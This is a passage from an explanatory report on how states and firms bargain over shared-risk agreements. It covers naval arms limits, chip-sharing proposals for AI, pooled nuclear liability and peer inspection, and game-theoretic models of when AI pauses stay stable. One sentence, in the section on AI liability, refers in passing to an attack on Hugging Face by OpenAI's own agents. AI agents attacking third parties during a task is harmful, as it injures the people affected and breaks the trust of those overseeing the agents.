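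Trade talks give the argument some support. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions only when the US negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, they let even such deadlines pass. Fearon also cites a 1955 memo in which the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, reasoned like a hold-out. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return.

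Fearon did not test the theory systematically, and the two-deal model does not allow a compromise between the two deals. When parties can make any offer, bargaining theory is unclear on whether a longer future delays agreement. The risk of exclusion can also discourage parties in larger groups from holding out. For example, when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany suggested they might form a free trade area without Britain.

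One argument for starting with short AI agreements is that they leave the parties less to fight over. If Washington and Beijing thought a rule would determine their relative power for thirty years, each would have strong reasons to wait for better terms. They would have less reason to wait if the rule lasted a year, but each would also lose less by breaking it.

### The least ambitious member

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal wrote in a 1980 book on fisheries that where an arrangement needs the agreement of every significant party, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". For example, if three countries would accept cuts in their catch of at most 10%, 30% and 50%, they will agree to a cut of no more than 10%.

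This can happen even in bodies that are allowed to vote. Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* cites a database of international environmental arrangements in which unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases and the rule in practice in 79%.

They also describe several exceptions. A veto can protect a strong rule that already exists, as it did with the krill limit. The order of voting can also matter. Suppose one country wants a 40% cut and another wants 20%, and both prefer either cut to nothing. If they vote on the 40% cut first, the less ambitious country can reject it, knowing that the other will then accept 20%. If they vote on the 20% cut first, the more ambitious country can reject it and get 40%. This assumes that neither can credibly threaten to refuse everything.

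Underdal later added that only an indispensable party has a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force without the United States. His original claim also came with the condition that the parties consider the measure "only on its own merits", but negotiators often win a reluctant party's agreement by adding something else to the deal.

### Buying agreement, and what it costs

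A *side payment* is a benefit given to a party in return for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a safety measure is worth 60 to A and 30 to B but costs C 20, so C would veto it. If A pays C 25, A still gains 35, B gains 30 and C gains 5. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries have paid poorer ones since the early 1990s to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the promise of money helped persuade China and India to join.

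But C may be the only one that knows its real loss, so it can ask for 50, and B may start claiming a loss too. Payments can even encourage the harm. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon markets, some chemical plants appear to have produced more of a powerful greenhouse gas because they could earn money by destroying it. Paying the hold-out's allies is sometimes cheaper than paying the hold-out. Hovi and Sprinz describe how other European governments isolated Britain over a 1980s directive on pollution from large combustion plants by compensating its former allies, and Britain eventually gave way.

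Governments can also *link issues*, so that each gives way on the issue it cares about less. Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and most observers saw a connection. Linking issues means the parties don't have to pay each other in cash, but a dispute over one issue can spread to the other.

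A third possibility is to ask less of some members than of others, though an exemption is probably easier to defend when it has an end date. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its original limits, and this worked well. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for developing countries, including China, which became the world's largest emitter within about a decade. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a treaty on those terms.

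Finally, the parties can agree on wording that each side interprets differently. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland committed the parties to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Unionists treated disarmament as a condition for sharing power with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), but Sinn Féin did not accept this condition. More precise wording might well have prevented any agreement, but the dispute helped bring down the power-sharing government more than once before the IRA finished disarming in 2005. Such ambiguity makes sense if the parties will find the question easier to settle later, but it is dangerous if one of them can cause irreversible harm in the meantime while claiming to comply.

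### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building more battleships than they could comfortably afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited their fleets. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these long-term allowances:

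| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Compared with the United States | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Japan wanted 70% of the American battleship tonnage, which its navy considered essential. The Americans insisted on 60%. When the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, asked Tokyo for advice, senior officials replied that if the conference failed, a much fiercer building race would follow and Japan could not keep up. Costlow (2022) quotes the reply in *Five Arms Control Lessons* and adds that Katō saw an advantage in limiting two countries that could outbuild his own. In Nash's terms, Japan had a poor fallback. The United States had a clearly better one because its shipyards could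 build more, though Congress's wish to save money weakened it slightly.

The United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes as compensation for Japan's lower ratio. The clause covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore, and Japan accepted similar limits on islands of its own, including Formosa. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have had no major base nearby. If distance and repairs had kept two fifths of the American battleships out of action, the two fleets would have been equal at 315,000 tons each.

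Each concession tended to require another. The original American plan was to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that schoolchildren had helped pay for. Japan insisted on keeping it, so the treaty let the United States complete two more modern ships and Britain build two. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, France asked for 350,000 tons and accepted half that, partly because of concessions on cruisers and submarines.

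The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. According to Costlow, Japan took the lead in heavy cruisers and meant them to substitute for the battleships it could not have. Talks to limit cruisers failed in 1927, and the three largest navies agreed on limits only in 1930. That year's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) also extended the pause in building new battleships to the end of 1936.

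The 1922 treaty also encouraged countries to build aircraft carriers. The U.S. Navy's historians note that the signatories had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances, and that each could convert two hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. On the day Japan agreed to it, one of them, Katō Kanji, was seen in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now". Japan's prospects outside the treaty improved as the United States failed to build even the ships it was allowed, and after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, its government had less interest in good relations with the other powers. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave. Under the treaty, one member's notice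 ended the limits for all five, so they expired at the end of 1936. The treaty that followed, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps), lists only the United States, France and Britain as its original parties.

Costlow blames the 1922 treaty for some of America's later weakness, because politicians expected further limits and were reluctant to pay for ships they might have to scrap. He also argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that governments had already decided to make. If so, those governments would probably have built too little even without the treaty. Limiting battleships for fourteen years was still a considerable achievement among powers that distrusted each other, though it did not stop them competing at sea or prevent a war.

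### What parties could trade over AI

The best-known proposal for a comparable bargain over AI is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by O'Keefe, a lawyer who had previously worked at OpenAI. Member states would regulate the most advanced AI systems on their territory, and the states that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others. Members would also work together to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from states that stay outside. The shared benefits would compensate states for accepting regulation, and the denial of chips would make staying outside less attractive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international body had certified its AI regulation.

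O'Keefe lists several weaknesses himself. Chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so denying them does more damage. Nobody knows yet how reliably members could verify what others do with their chips. States may be lenient towards their own leading companies or build advanced systems themselves. China is also trying to make its own chips. If it succeeds, it will have a better fallback, and the offer of foreign chips will lose much of its value, as the Washington ratio did for Japan.

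The plan also depends on allies refusing to sell, which they have often been reluctant to do. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022 after months of lobbying had failed to win allies' agreement (The Diplomat, 2023). In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups: close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia could not buy the chips at all, and most countries were in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports critics' complaints that the system was unenforceable, and argues that controls should not burden allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. A government that joined O'Keefe's scheme to get the chips could not be sure that the next American president would honour the offer.

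There is some evidence that access to American technology attracts countries. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) notes that Israel and Qatar joined Pax Silica within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But joining required no restraint on AI, so we can learn little from their decisions about how much restraint countries would accept in exchange for chips.

Chips are only one of the things that parties could offer:

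| Offer | Who might want it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | States that cannot make their own | The chips keep working after the buyer breaks the agreement |
| Use of models or computing over the internet | States without large data centres | The provider can cut off access for unrelated reasons |
| Test results, incident reports or inspections | Rivals that fear hidden progress | Visitors may learn trade secrets or find targets |
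| Security guarantees, such as a promise not to attack data centres | States that fear falling behind | The promise may not survive a shift in power |

O'Keefe warns that a state might accept shared chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Access over the internet avoids this but makes the receiving state dependent on the provider. A mixture may work best, giving a state training and some computing capacity of its own early on, and more valuable access for as long as it complies.

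Transparency raises fears of spying, which made the Soviet Union wary of inspectors under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later compared an inspector to a mouse that would always go for the cheese. Developers have similar worries about their methods, so they could more easily agree to share accident reports, which reveal less, than to let rivals examine how they train their models.

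Security guarantees address the hardest problem, which arises when a pause would let one state keep a small lead and later turn it into a decisive one. The other state can retaliate against cheating only while it still has the power. Fearon notes that the usual threat to stop cooperating may not work in such cases. A guarantee is more convincing if the weaker state keeps something that protects it, as Japan did when the United States agreed not to fortify Guam.

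### Signs of a working compromise

A compromise has an effect if it makes a member change its plans. The Washington treaty named the ships each power could keep and set deadlines of six months for disabling most of the others and eighteen months for scrapping them. Governments had already meant to save money, so only part of this reduction was due to the treaty. A similar check for AI would compare a developer's commitments with its existing release schedule. If the developer promises to run tests it was going to run anyway, the other members have gained very little.

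Hard bargaining over details can be a good sign. Fearon argues that governments have little reason to fight over terms they don't expect to follow, and may readily sign something vague. When the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated their first limits on nuclear missiles around 1970, they argued at length about which missiles to count, and by then satellites could check the count. But negotiators also fight over prestige, so a long dispute is weak evidence by itself that they expect to follow the terms.

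The wording should let members recognise a breach without asking the accused member how it interprets the text. The Washington treaty defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when fully equipped but without fuel or reserve water, because navies had measured it differently. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" has no such definition. Others would notice if a member broke a promise to give outside testers a model thirty days before release, provided the text also said which models it covered.

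What the agreement leaves out also matters. A limit on the computing power used to train a model might lead developers to improve smaller models or run many more copies of them, just as the limit on battleships led navies to build cruisers. Some shifting is harmless, and a group can extend its limits later. But if members move most of their effort into something equally dangerous that the agreement doesn't cover, the agreement has failed even if they all comply.

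## Dividing duties and liability among the members

The Washington treaty specified which ships each navy had to scrap. Many promises to manage a shared risk are vaguer and commit the whole group to a result. If the group then falls short, or an accident hurts somebody outside it, the members have to work out who should have acted and who will pay.

### One loss and three parties

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, run a pipeline together, and a leak does 100 of damage to a farmer. A court decides that A is to blame for 20 of it, B for 30 and C for 50, but C is bankrupt. The law has three main ways of dealing with this:

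| Form of liability | What each company owes the farmer | What the farmer can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Several | Only its own share | 50 (20 from A and 30 from B) |
| Joint | A single debt of 100, which all three owe together | 100, but traditionally only by suing them together |
| Joint and several | The whole 100, until somebody has paid it | 100, from A alone, from B alone or from both |

In 1879 the House of Lords held that a creditor who had won a judgment against some joint debtors could not sue another, even if the judgment was still unpaid. Under that rule, a farmer who sued C alone would have ended up with nothing. Parliament abolished the rule in 1978. People now often say "joint" when they mean "joint and several".

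Under joint and several liability, the farmer will probably go to whichever company is easiest to sue. If A pays the full 100, it can recover 30 from B, but its claim for 50 against C is worthless, so A bears 70. Some legal systems divide C's unpaid 50 between A and B in proportion to their shares, so that A bears 40 in total and B bears 60.

The choice also affects how careful the companies are. Suppose C has assets of 20 and a 10% chance each year of causing a loss of 100, which a precaution costing 3 a year would prevent. The precaution would save C only 2 a year (10% of 20), so C does not buy it. Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*, because it can't lose more than it has. If A and B have to pay the other 80, the precaution saves them 8 a year, so they could gain by paying the 3 themselves. This works only if they can see what C is doing. Sharing liability also gives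 a rich, careful company a good reason not to join a group with a poor, careless one.

### Shared responsibility between states

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed shared responsibility among states in Article 47 of its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible. It can't collect more than its total loss, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others. The article does not say that each state owes the whole amount, and the Commission warned in its commentary against simply importing terms such as "joint and several" from national law.

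Nauru's claim against Australia raised the question of whether one member of a joint administration can be liable for all the harm done under it. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly administered the island, with Australia running it for all three, while mining removed much of its phosphate and left the land unusable. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that the other two should be in court as well. In 1992 the International Court of Justice allowed the case to continue, but it did not decide whether Australia would owe all of the compensation or only part. Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed A$12 million each.

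A victim cannot always choose one state in this way. In 1995 the court refused to hear Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor, because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. The most culpable state may therefore protect the others as well as itself by not accepting the court's jurisdiction.

Article 47 also covers only the *same* wrongful act. If two states each illegally dump chemicals in a river, and the fish die only because of the combination, the states have committed two separate acts but caused one injury. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020) proposed principles for such cases in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*. States that contribute to an "indivisible injury", harm that nobody can split into a part caused by each state, through one or more wrongful acts would share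 responsibility for it, and may be jointly and severally liable.

The principles are scholars' interpretation of the law, and no state has to follow them. *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel* (2020) argues that they make the subject more complex. Chimni, in *The Articles on State Responsibility and the Guiding Principles of Shared Responsibility*, argues that the drafters should have challenged the Commission's articles instead of building on them. The river example suggests that the gap is real, but a state that wants to be sure of compensation would do better with a treaty that specifies who pays.

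Article IV of the Space Liability Convention of 1972, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, sets out who is liable when two states' satellites collide and the debris damages a third state's property. If the debris lands on a city, the two states are jointly and severally liable to the third, whether or not either was at fault. If it hits a satellite, liability depends on fault.

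The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* divides the burden between two jointly liable states according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish each one's share of the fault. For example, if the damage is 100 and one state was 70% to blame, the injured state can still collect all 100 from the other, which can then claim 70 back.

Article V also makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable. They can agree how to split the cost, and a state that has paid can claim from its partners, but the victim can still collect the full amount from any one of them. The states that chose to work together therefore bear the risk that a partner won't pay, rather than the victim, who had no choice.

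States have rarely used the convention. The best-known claim followed the crash of a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite in northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million three years later. It had launched the satellite alone, so the case did not test how a state that pays compensation recovers money from its partners.

### A duty that belongs to everyone

Liability rules apply after something has gone wrong. Before that, the members have to do the work, and a duty they all owe can easily go undone.

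Suppose a product may have a dangerous flaw, and a test by any one member would find it. The test costs 10, and each member loses 100 if nobody does it. A company on its own would obviously run the test. In a group whose members can't communicate, each may hope that another will do it. Let $q$ be the chance that a given member does not test. If all $n$ members behave alike, each is indifferent between testing and waiting when

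$$10 = 100\,q^{\,n-1}.$$

With two members, $q$ is 10%, and the chance that neither tests is 1%. With five members, $q$ rises to about 56%, and the chance that nobody tests is $q^5$, or about 5.6%. Adding three members who could have prevented the accident therefore makes it more than five times as likely. This assumes the members never discuss who should run the test. Assigning it to a named member removes the uncertainty.

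Rich countries committed in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 to a joint goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in poorer countries. By the OECD's count, they reached about $83 billion in 2020 and passed the goal only in 2022. It was hard to say which government had broken its promise, because the accord gave no country a share of the total.

The European Union handled its Kyoto Protocol target better. Its fifteen members at the time jointly promised to cut emissions by 8%, then set a target for each country, from a 28% cut for Luxembourg to an increase of up to 27% for Portugal. The group met its joint target, but if it had missed, each country would have been responsible for its own target.

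When a task is hard to divide, a *lead party* can do it for everyone. It needs money and the authority to act without asking the others each time. It will also want the others to promise in advance to share any damages, since a claimant may well sue the party that did the work, as Nauru did. A deadline is most useful if another member must take over when it is missed. For instance, if A has not tested the product by 1 March, B runs the test and bills A. Public reports help if they list what each member did, because a group total, such as 90% of tasks completed, doesn't show who was late.

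Assigning a task to one member may lead the others to stop paying attention, though they are less likely to if they remain liable for the result. A group can therefore assign tasks individually and keep liability joint, much as partners in a space launch can.

### The American nuclear insurance pool

American nuclear operators share the cost of each other's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator is financially responsible for damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and two layers of insurance cover the claims.

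The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each plant site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in this pool, including one closed reactor at San Onofre in California. The two layers together come to about $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2026) gives $15.35 billion because it counts only 94 reactors. A surcharge of up to 5% can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

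If an accident did $3 billion of damage, the plant's own insurance would cover the first $500 million. The remaining $2.5 billion would come to about $26 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors elsewhere would owe $263 million for an accident it didn't cause. The operator at fault would pay the same amount per reactor as the others, but would also have to clean up its ruined plant. No operator owes another's share, so liability within the pool is several, but the federal government guarantees the full amount.

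The law also limits what each owner pays in a year to $24.7 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Collecting the full $158 million would therefore take more than six years. The limit protects the owners from bankruptcy but may delay payments to victims.

Operators owe nothing for damage above the cap, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for the rest. Critics call this a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation in 2011 and damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. For a similar accident in the United States, operators would owe at most $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims would be more certain of getting money than through the ordinary courts, since a utility that caused such an accident might well be bankrupt.

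The operators have never had to pay into the second layer. The largest set of claims came from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, and insurers settled them for about $71 million, well within the first layer. Insurers had cover available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and they advanced living expenses to families who left. This is good evidence that the private insurance works, but little evidence of how the owners of 95 reactors would react to a bill for another operator's accident.

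The pool gives operators only a weak financial reason to watch each other. If the chance of an accident that used up the whole pool were one in a thousand per year, each reactor's expected payment would be about $158,000 a year, compared with an average first-layer premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. Few companies would let competitors inspect their plants to save part of $158,000, so the close supervision that developed must have had another cause.

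### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities saw that one company's accident could threaten the whole industry, because the public and regulators might turn against every plant. Nine months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they would set standards and inspect each other's plants. They also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation.

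By 2010, INPO was inspecting each site about every two years with a team of roughly 20 people, some of them on loan from utilities other than the one being inspected. INPO graded the plants from 1 (best) to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the utilities' chief executives into a private room and read out every plant's grade, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

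Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study of the industry, called this "management by embarrassment". He found that INPO's board of utility executives rarely overruled its staff. The staff also built relationships with the chief executives, so they could appeal to them when a plant manager ignored INPO. During its first 15 years, INPO sometimes persuaded companies to shut plants or delay starting them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

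Insurance added to the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each reactor site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own, provides it. NEIL charged less for plants with good INPO grades. It also expected its members to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. INPO membership was formally voluntary, but a utility that left could have lost its insurance and then its right to run the plant.

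INPO's best-known success also shows the limits of peer pressure. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. More than two years of criticism from other utilities had not fixed the plant, and it took a regulator with legal authority to close it, though the industry saw the episode as proof of INPO's power.

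INPO also kept its findings secret. It argued that plant staff would speak less frankly if the public could read the reports, and it fought a nine-year court case to keep them private. Rees got INPO documents only because one member, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was a federal agency and had to release them. In the 1980s, a review by industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. Secrecy probably made the inspections more candid, but it also meant that people living near a badly run plant depended on INPO to tell the regulator.

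Emergency shutdowns at American plants have fallen sharply since the 1980s, and so has workers' exposure to radiation. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island and the operators gained experience. Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through part of the reactor's steel lid.

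### Proposals to pool liability for AI

Several recent proposals would apply parts of this system to frontier developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a law requiring them to insure against catastrophic accidents. He wants the law to encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. He also wants it to ban *pure captives*, insurers that belong to a single company. A captive mostly covers its owner's losses with the owner's own money, and no outsider has much reason to check how careful the owner is. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not pay for the research.

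*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a mutual modeled on NEIL, and adds *catastrophe bonds*. Investors in such a bond receive high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If they demand 5 percentage points more interest than on a safe bond, they probably think the chance of the disaster is below 5% a year. The extra interest would give the public a rough estimate of the danger, based on the judgment of investors with money at stake.

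NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, is only a partial precedent for an AI mutual. It covers damage to its members' own plants, while the law requires operators to cover harm to the public through the Price-Anderson pool. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to outsiders, which developers have less reason to insure voluntarily. Trout accepts that such a mutual is unlikely to form without legislation.

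Insurance can also make companies less careful, which economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose a precaution costs a developer 5 and reduces the expected damage by 12. A solvent developer that is liable for all the damage will take the precaution. In a pool where six developers share every loss equally, the developer would save only 2, so it wouldn't take the precaution. If each developer bears half of its own losses and the pool covers the rest, the developer saves 7 (6 on its own half and 1 on its share of the other half), so the precaution is worthwhile again. The mutual could also charge careless members more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. In Trout's analysis, insurance reduces harm only if measures like these more than make up for the moral hazard.

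Another option is shared residual liability, the subject of a July 2025 paper by Benjamin Gil Friedman that Trout cites. Other companies would be liable for whatever the company at fault could not pay. If an accident did $60 billion of damage and the developer at fault could pay $40 billion, five others might owe $4 billion each. Developers would have more incentive to be careful than under equal sharing, because the one at fault would lose everything it had before the others paid anything. The others would also have good reason to watch a small company with dangerous models and little money.

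Pooling would be harder for AI developers than for reactor operators. There are far fewer developers, so each would have to pay much more. Six companies would need to put in about $2.6 billion each to match the nuclear pool's $15.5 billion, and $15 billion each to cover damage on the scale of Fukushima. They would also have to agree on how to measure their shares. Reactors are a natural unit for dividing liability, but a developer with one very capable model may create more risk than a rival with ten ordinary ones.

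Accidents may also come in clusters, because developers use similar methods. If six companies each had an independent 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of two or more having one would be only about 0.15%. If there were a further 0.5% chance that a shared flaw caused accidents at all six, the pool would be more likely to face six claims at once than two unrelated ones. With six claims, a fund meant for one accident would cover about a sixth of the damage.

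Deciding who is liable for what is also difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes and how much cover incidents of different severity need. Responsibility for a radiation leak is fairly simple to assign because the leak comes from a particular plant with a licensed operator. Responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face was also fairly simple to assign once OpenAI had come forward, because the company was running its own agents. But several parties may have contributed to the harm when a customer gives an agent careless instructions or a stranger removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

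Both Trout and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describe advantages of *exclusive* liability, under which the law makes one party pay for all the damage, as it does with nuclear reactor operators. This makes insurance simpler, and the companies in the supply chain don't each have to buy cover for the same accident. But if only the developer were liable, a bank would have less reason to limit an agent's access to its systems. An insurer might then require developers to restrict what their customers can do, and developers could lose sales to a rival outside the pool.

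An AI equivalent of INPO would also have to deal with competition among its members. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so a utility that let in another company's engineer was unlikely to lose customers to that company. But an Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI could learn things that would be very valuable commercially to Anthropic. Outside auditors like those the White House Accord calls for would reduce this problem, though a chief executive may find it easier to ignore criticism from an auditor than from the heads of rival companies.

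An American utility can't run a reactor without a federal licence and the insurance it requires. AI developers need no comparable licence, so the most careless company could refuse to join. A law could make membership a condition of selling advanced models in the United States. Such a law would have much less effect on a foreign developer that publishes its model weights for free.

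## Testing whether members gain by keeping the agreement

No licensing authority can make the United States and China keep their promises to each other, so an agreement between them has to be self-enforcing. The earlier ten-party example covered members that leave openly, but a member can also stay in the group and secretly break its promise.

A government tempted to break the agreement will compare what it could gain before the others notice with what it would lose afterwards. It has something to lose only if the agreement leaves it better off than no agreement would. The others also have to discover the breach in time and be willing to respond, even though responding will usually hurt them too.

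### How much the future has to matter

Suppose two members decide each year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year a member does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both comply than if both cheat. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the warehouse companies deciding whether to buy sprinklers faced one too.

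Now suppose the two expect to go on dealing with each other indefinitely. Each complies until the other cheats, and after that never complies again. Let $\delta$ be the value today of receiving 1 next year. A member that always complies gets 3 every year, while one that cheats gets 5 once and 1 every year after that. Complying is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

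By cheating, a member would gain 2 now but lose 2 in every later year. It will therefore keep its word if it values a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year.

The value of $\delta$ also depends on whether the member thinks the agreement will last. A government might value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's but see a 50% chance that a new president will abandon the agreement anyway. Its $\delta$ is then 0.45, so it will cheat.

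A fixed end date also gives members a reason to cheat. If both know that the agreement ends for good after five years, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the fifth. Since both will cheat in the fifth year anyway, they have nothing to lose by cheating in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. People in laboratory games often cooperate for a while despite this, but a short AI agreement would be safer if the parties expected to renew it.

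So far the other member has noticed the cheating after a year. If the cheater gets 5 a year for four years before anyone notices, the condition becomes

$$\delta^4 \ge \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge 0.84.$$

A member gains by keeping the agreement only if it values a benefit on the day its cheating would be discovered at least half as much as the same benefit today. Most governments could probably pass this test even if cheating took four years to discover, provided they discounted the future only at ordinary interest rates. With AI, the bigger worry is what a cheater could achieve before anyone notices.

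### When one breach could win the contest

As Fearon noted, the threat to stop cooperating may not deter a state that could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose a breach stays hidden for $L$ years, and the cheater then has a probability $w$ of having won outright. If it has won, it keeps getting 5 a year for good, and otherwise it drops to 1 as before. It will comply only if

$$\delta^L (1-w) \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

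The table shows the lowest $\delta$ at which a member complies:

| Years before discovery | No chance of winning outright | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If the chance of winning is above 50%, the member will cheat no matter how much it cares about the future. A larger prize lowers this threshold. If the winner got 10 a year instead of 5, the member would cheat at any chance above about 22%, even if the others noticed after one year.

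*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, notes that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single game than a repeated one, which would give developers less reason to cooperate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accordingly compares possible AI agreements by how much the first state to break one would raise its chance of winning the race. By this standard, an agreement that relies only on verification may look unstable, because a state could suddenly break it and start racing again.

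A country's chance of winning by breaking the agreement can also grow while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If it secretly continues development from the start of the pause, it therefore needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After one year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI has improved while they complied.

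In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from the pause before paying for monitoring, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a breach that nobody answers in time. A country will comply if it expects the other to catch it in time with a probability of at least

$$\frac{3.2-2.5}{3.2-1.0} \approx 32\%.$$

The chance of detection needed to make cheating unattractive is surprisingly low, but at that level a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

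As the catch-up time falls, the countries have to pay more for monitoring to keep the chance of detection at 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost starts at about 0.9 and exceeds 1.5 after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, they could sustain the pause for 31.8 months, and if it were twice as expensive, they could not start one. The countries have less time when they are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

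Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as a victory. In the same example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. Still, Gan seems right that if computing power keeps growing, a level of inspection that is good enough at the start of a pause may not be good enough two years later.

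### What happens in a race without an agreement

The gain from an agreement depends partly on how dangerous a race would be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how many precautions competing teams would give up to build a very powerful AI first.

In the model, each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of precautions $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the team's $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number $e$ measures *enmity*, and at $e=1$ a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

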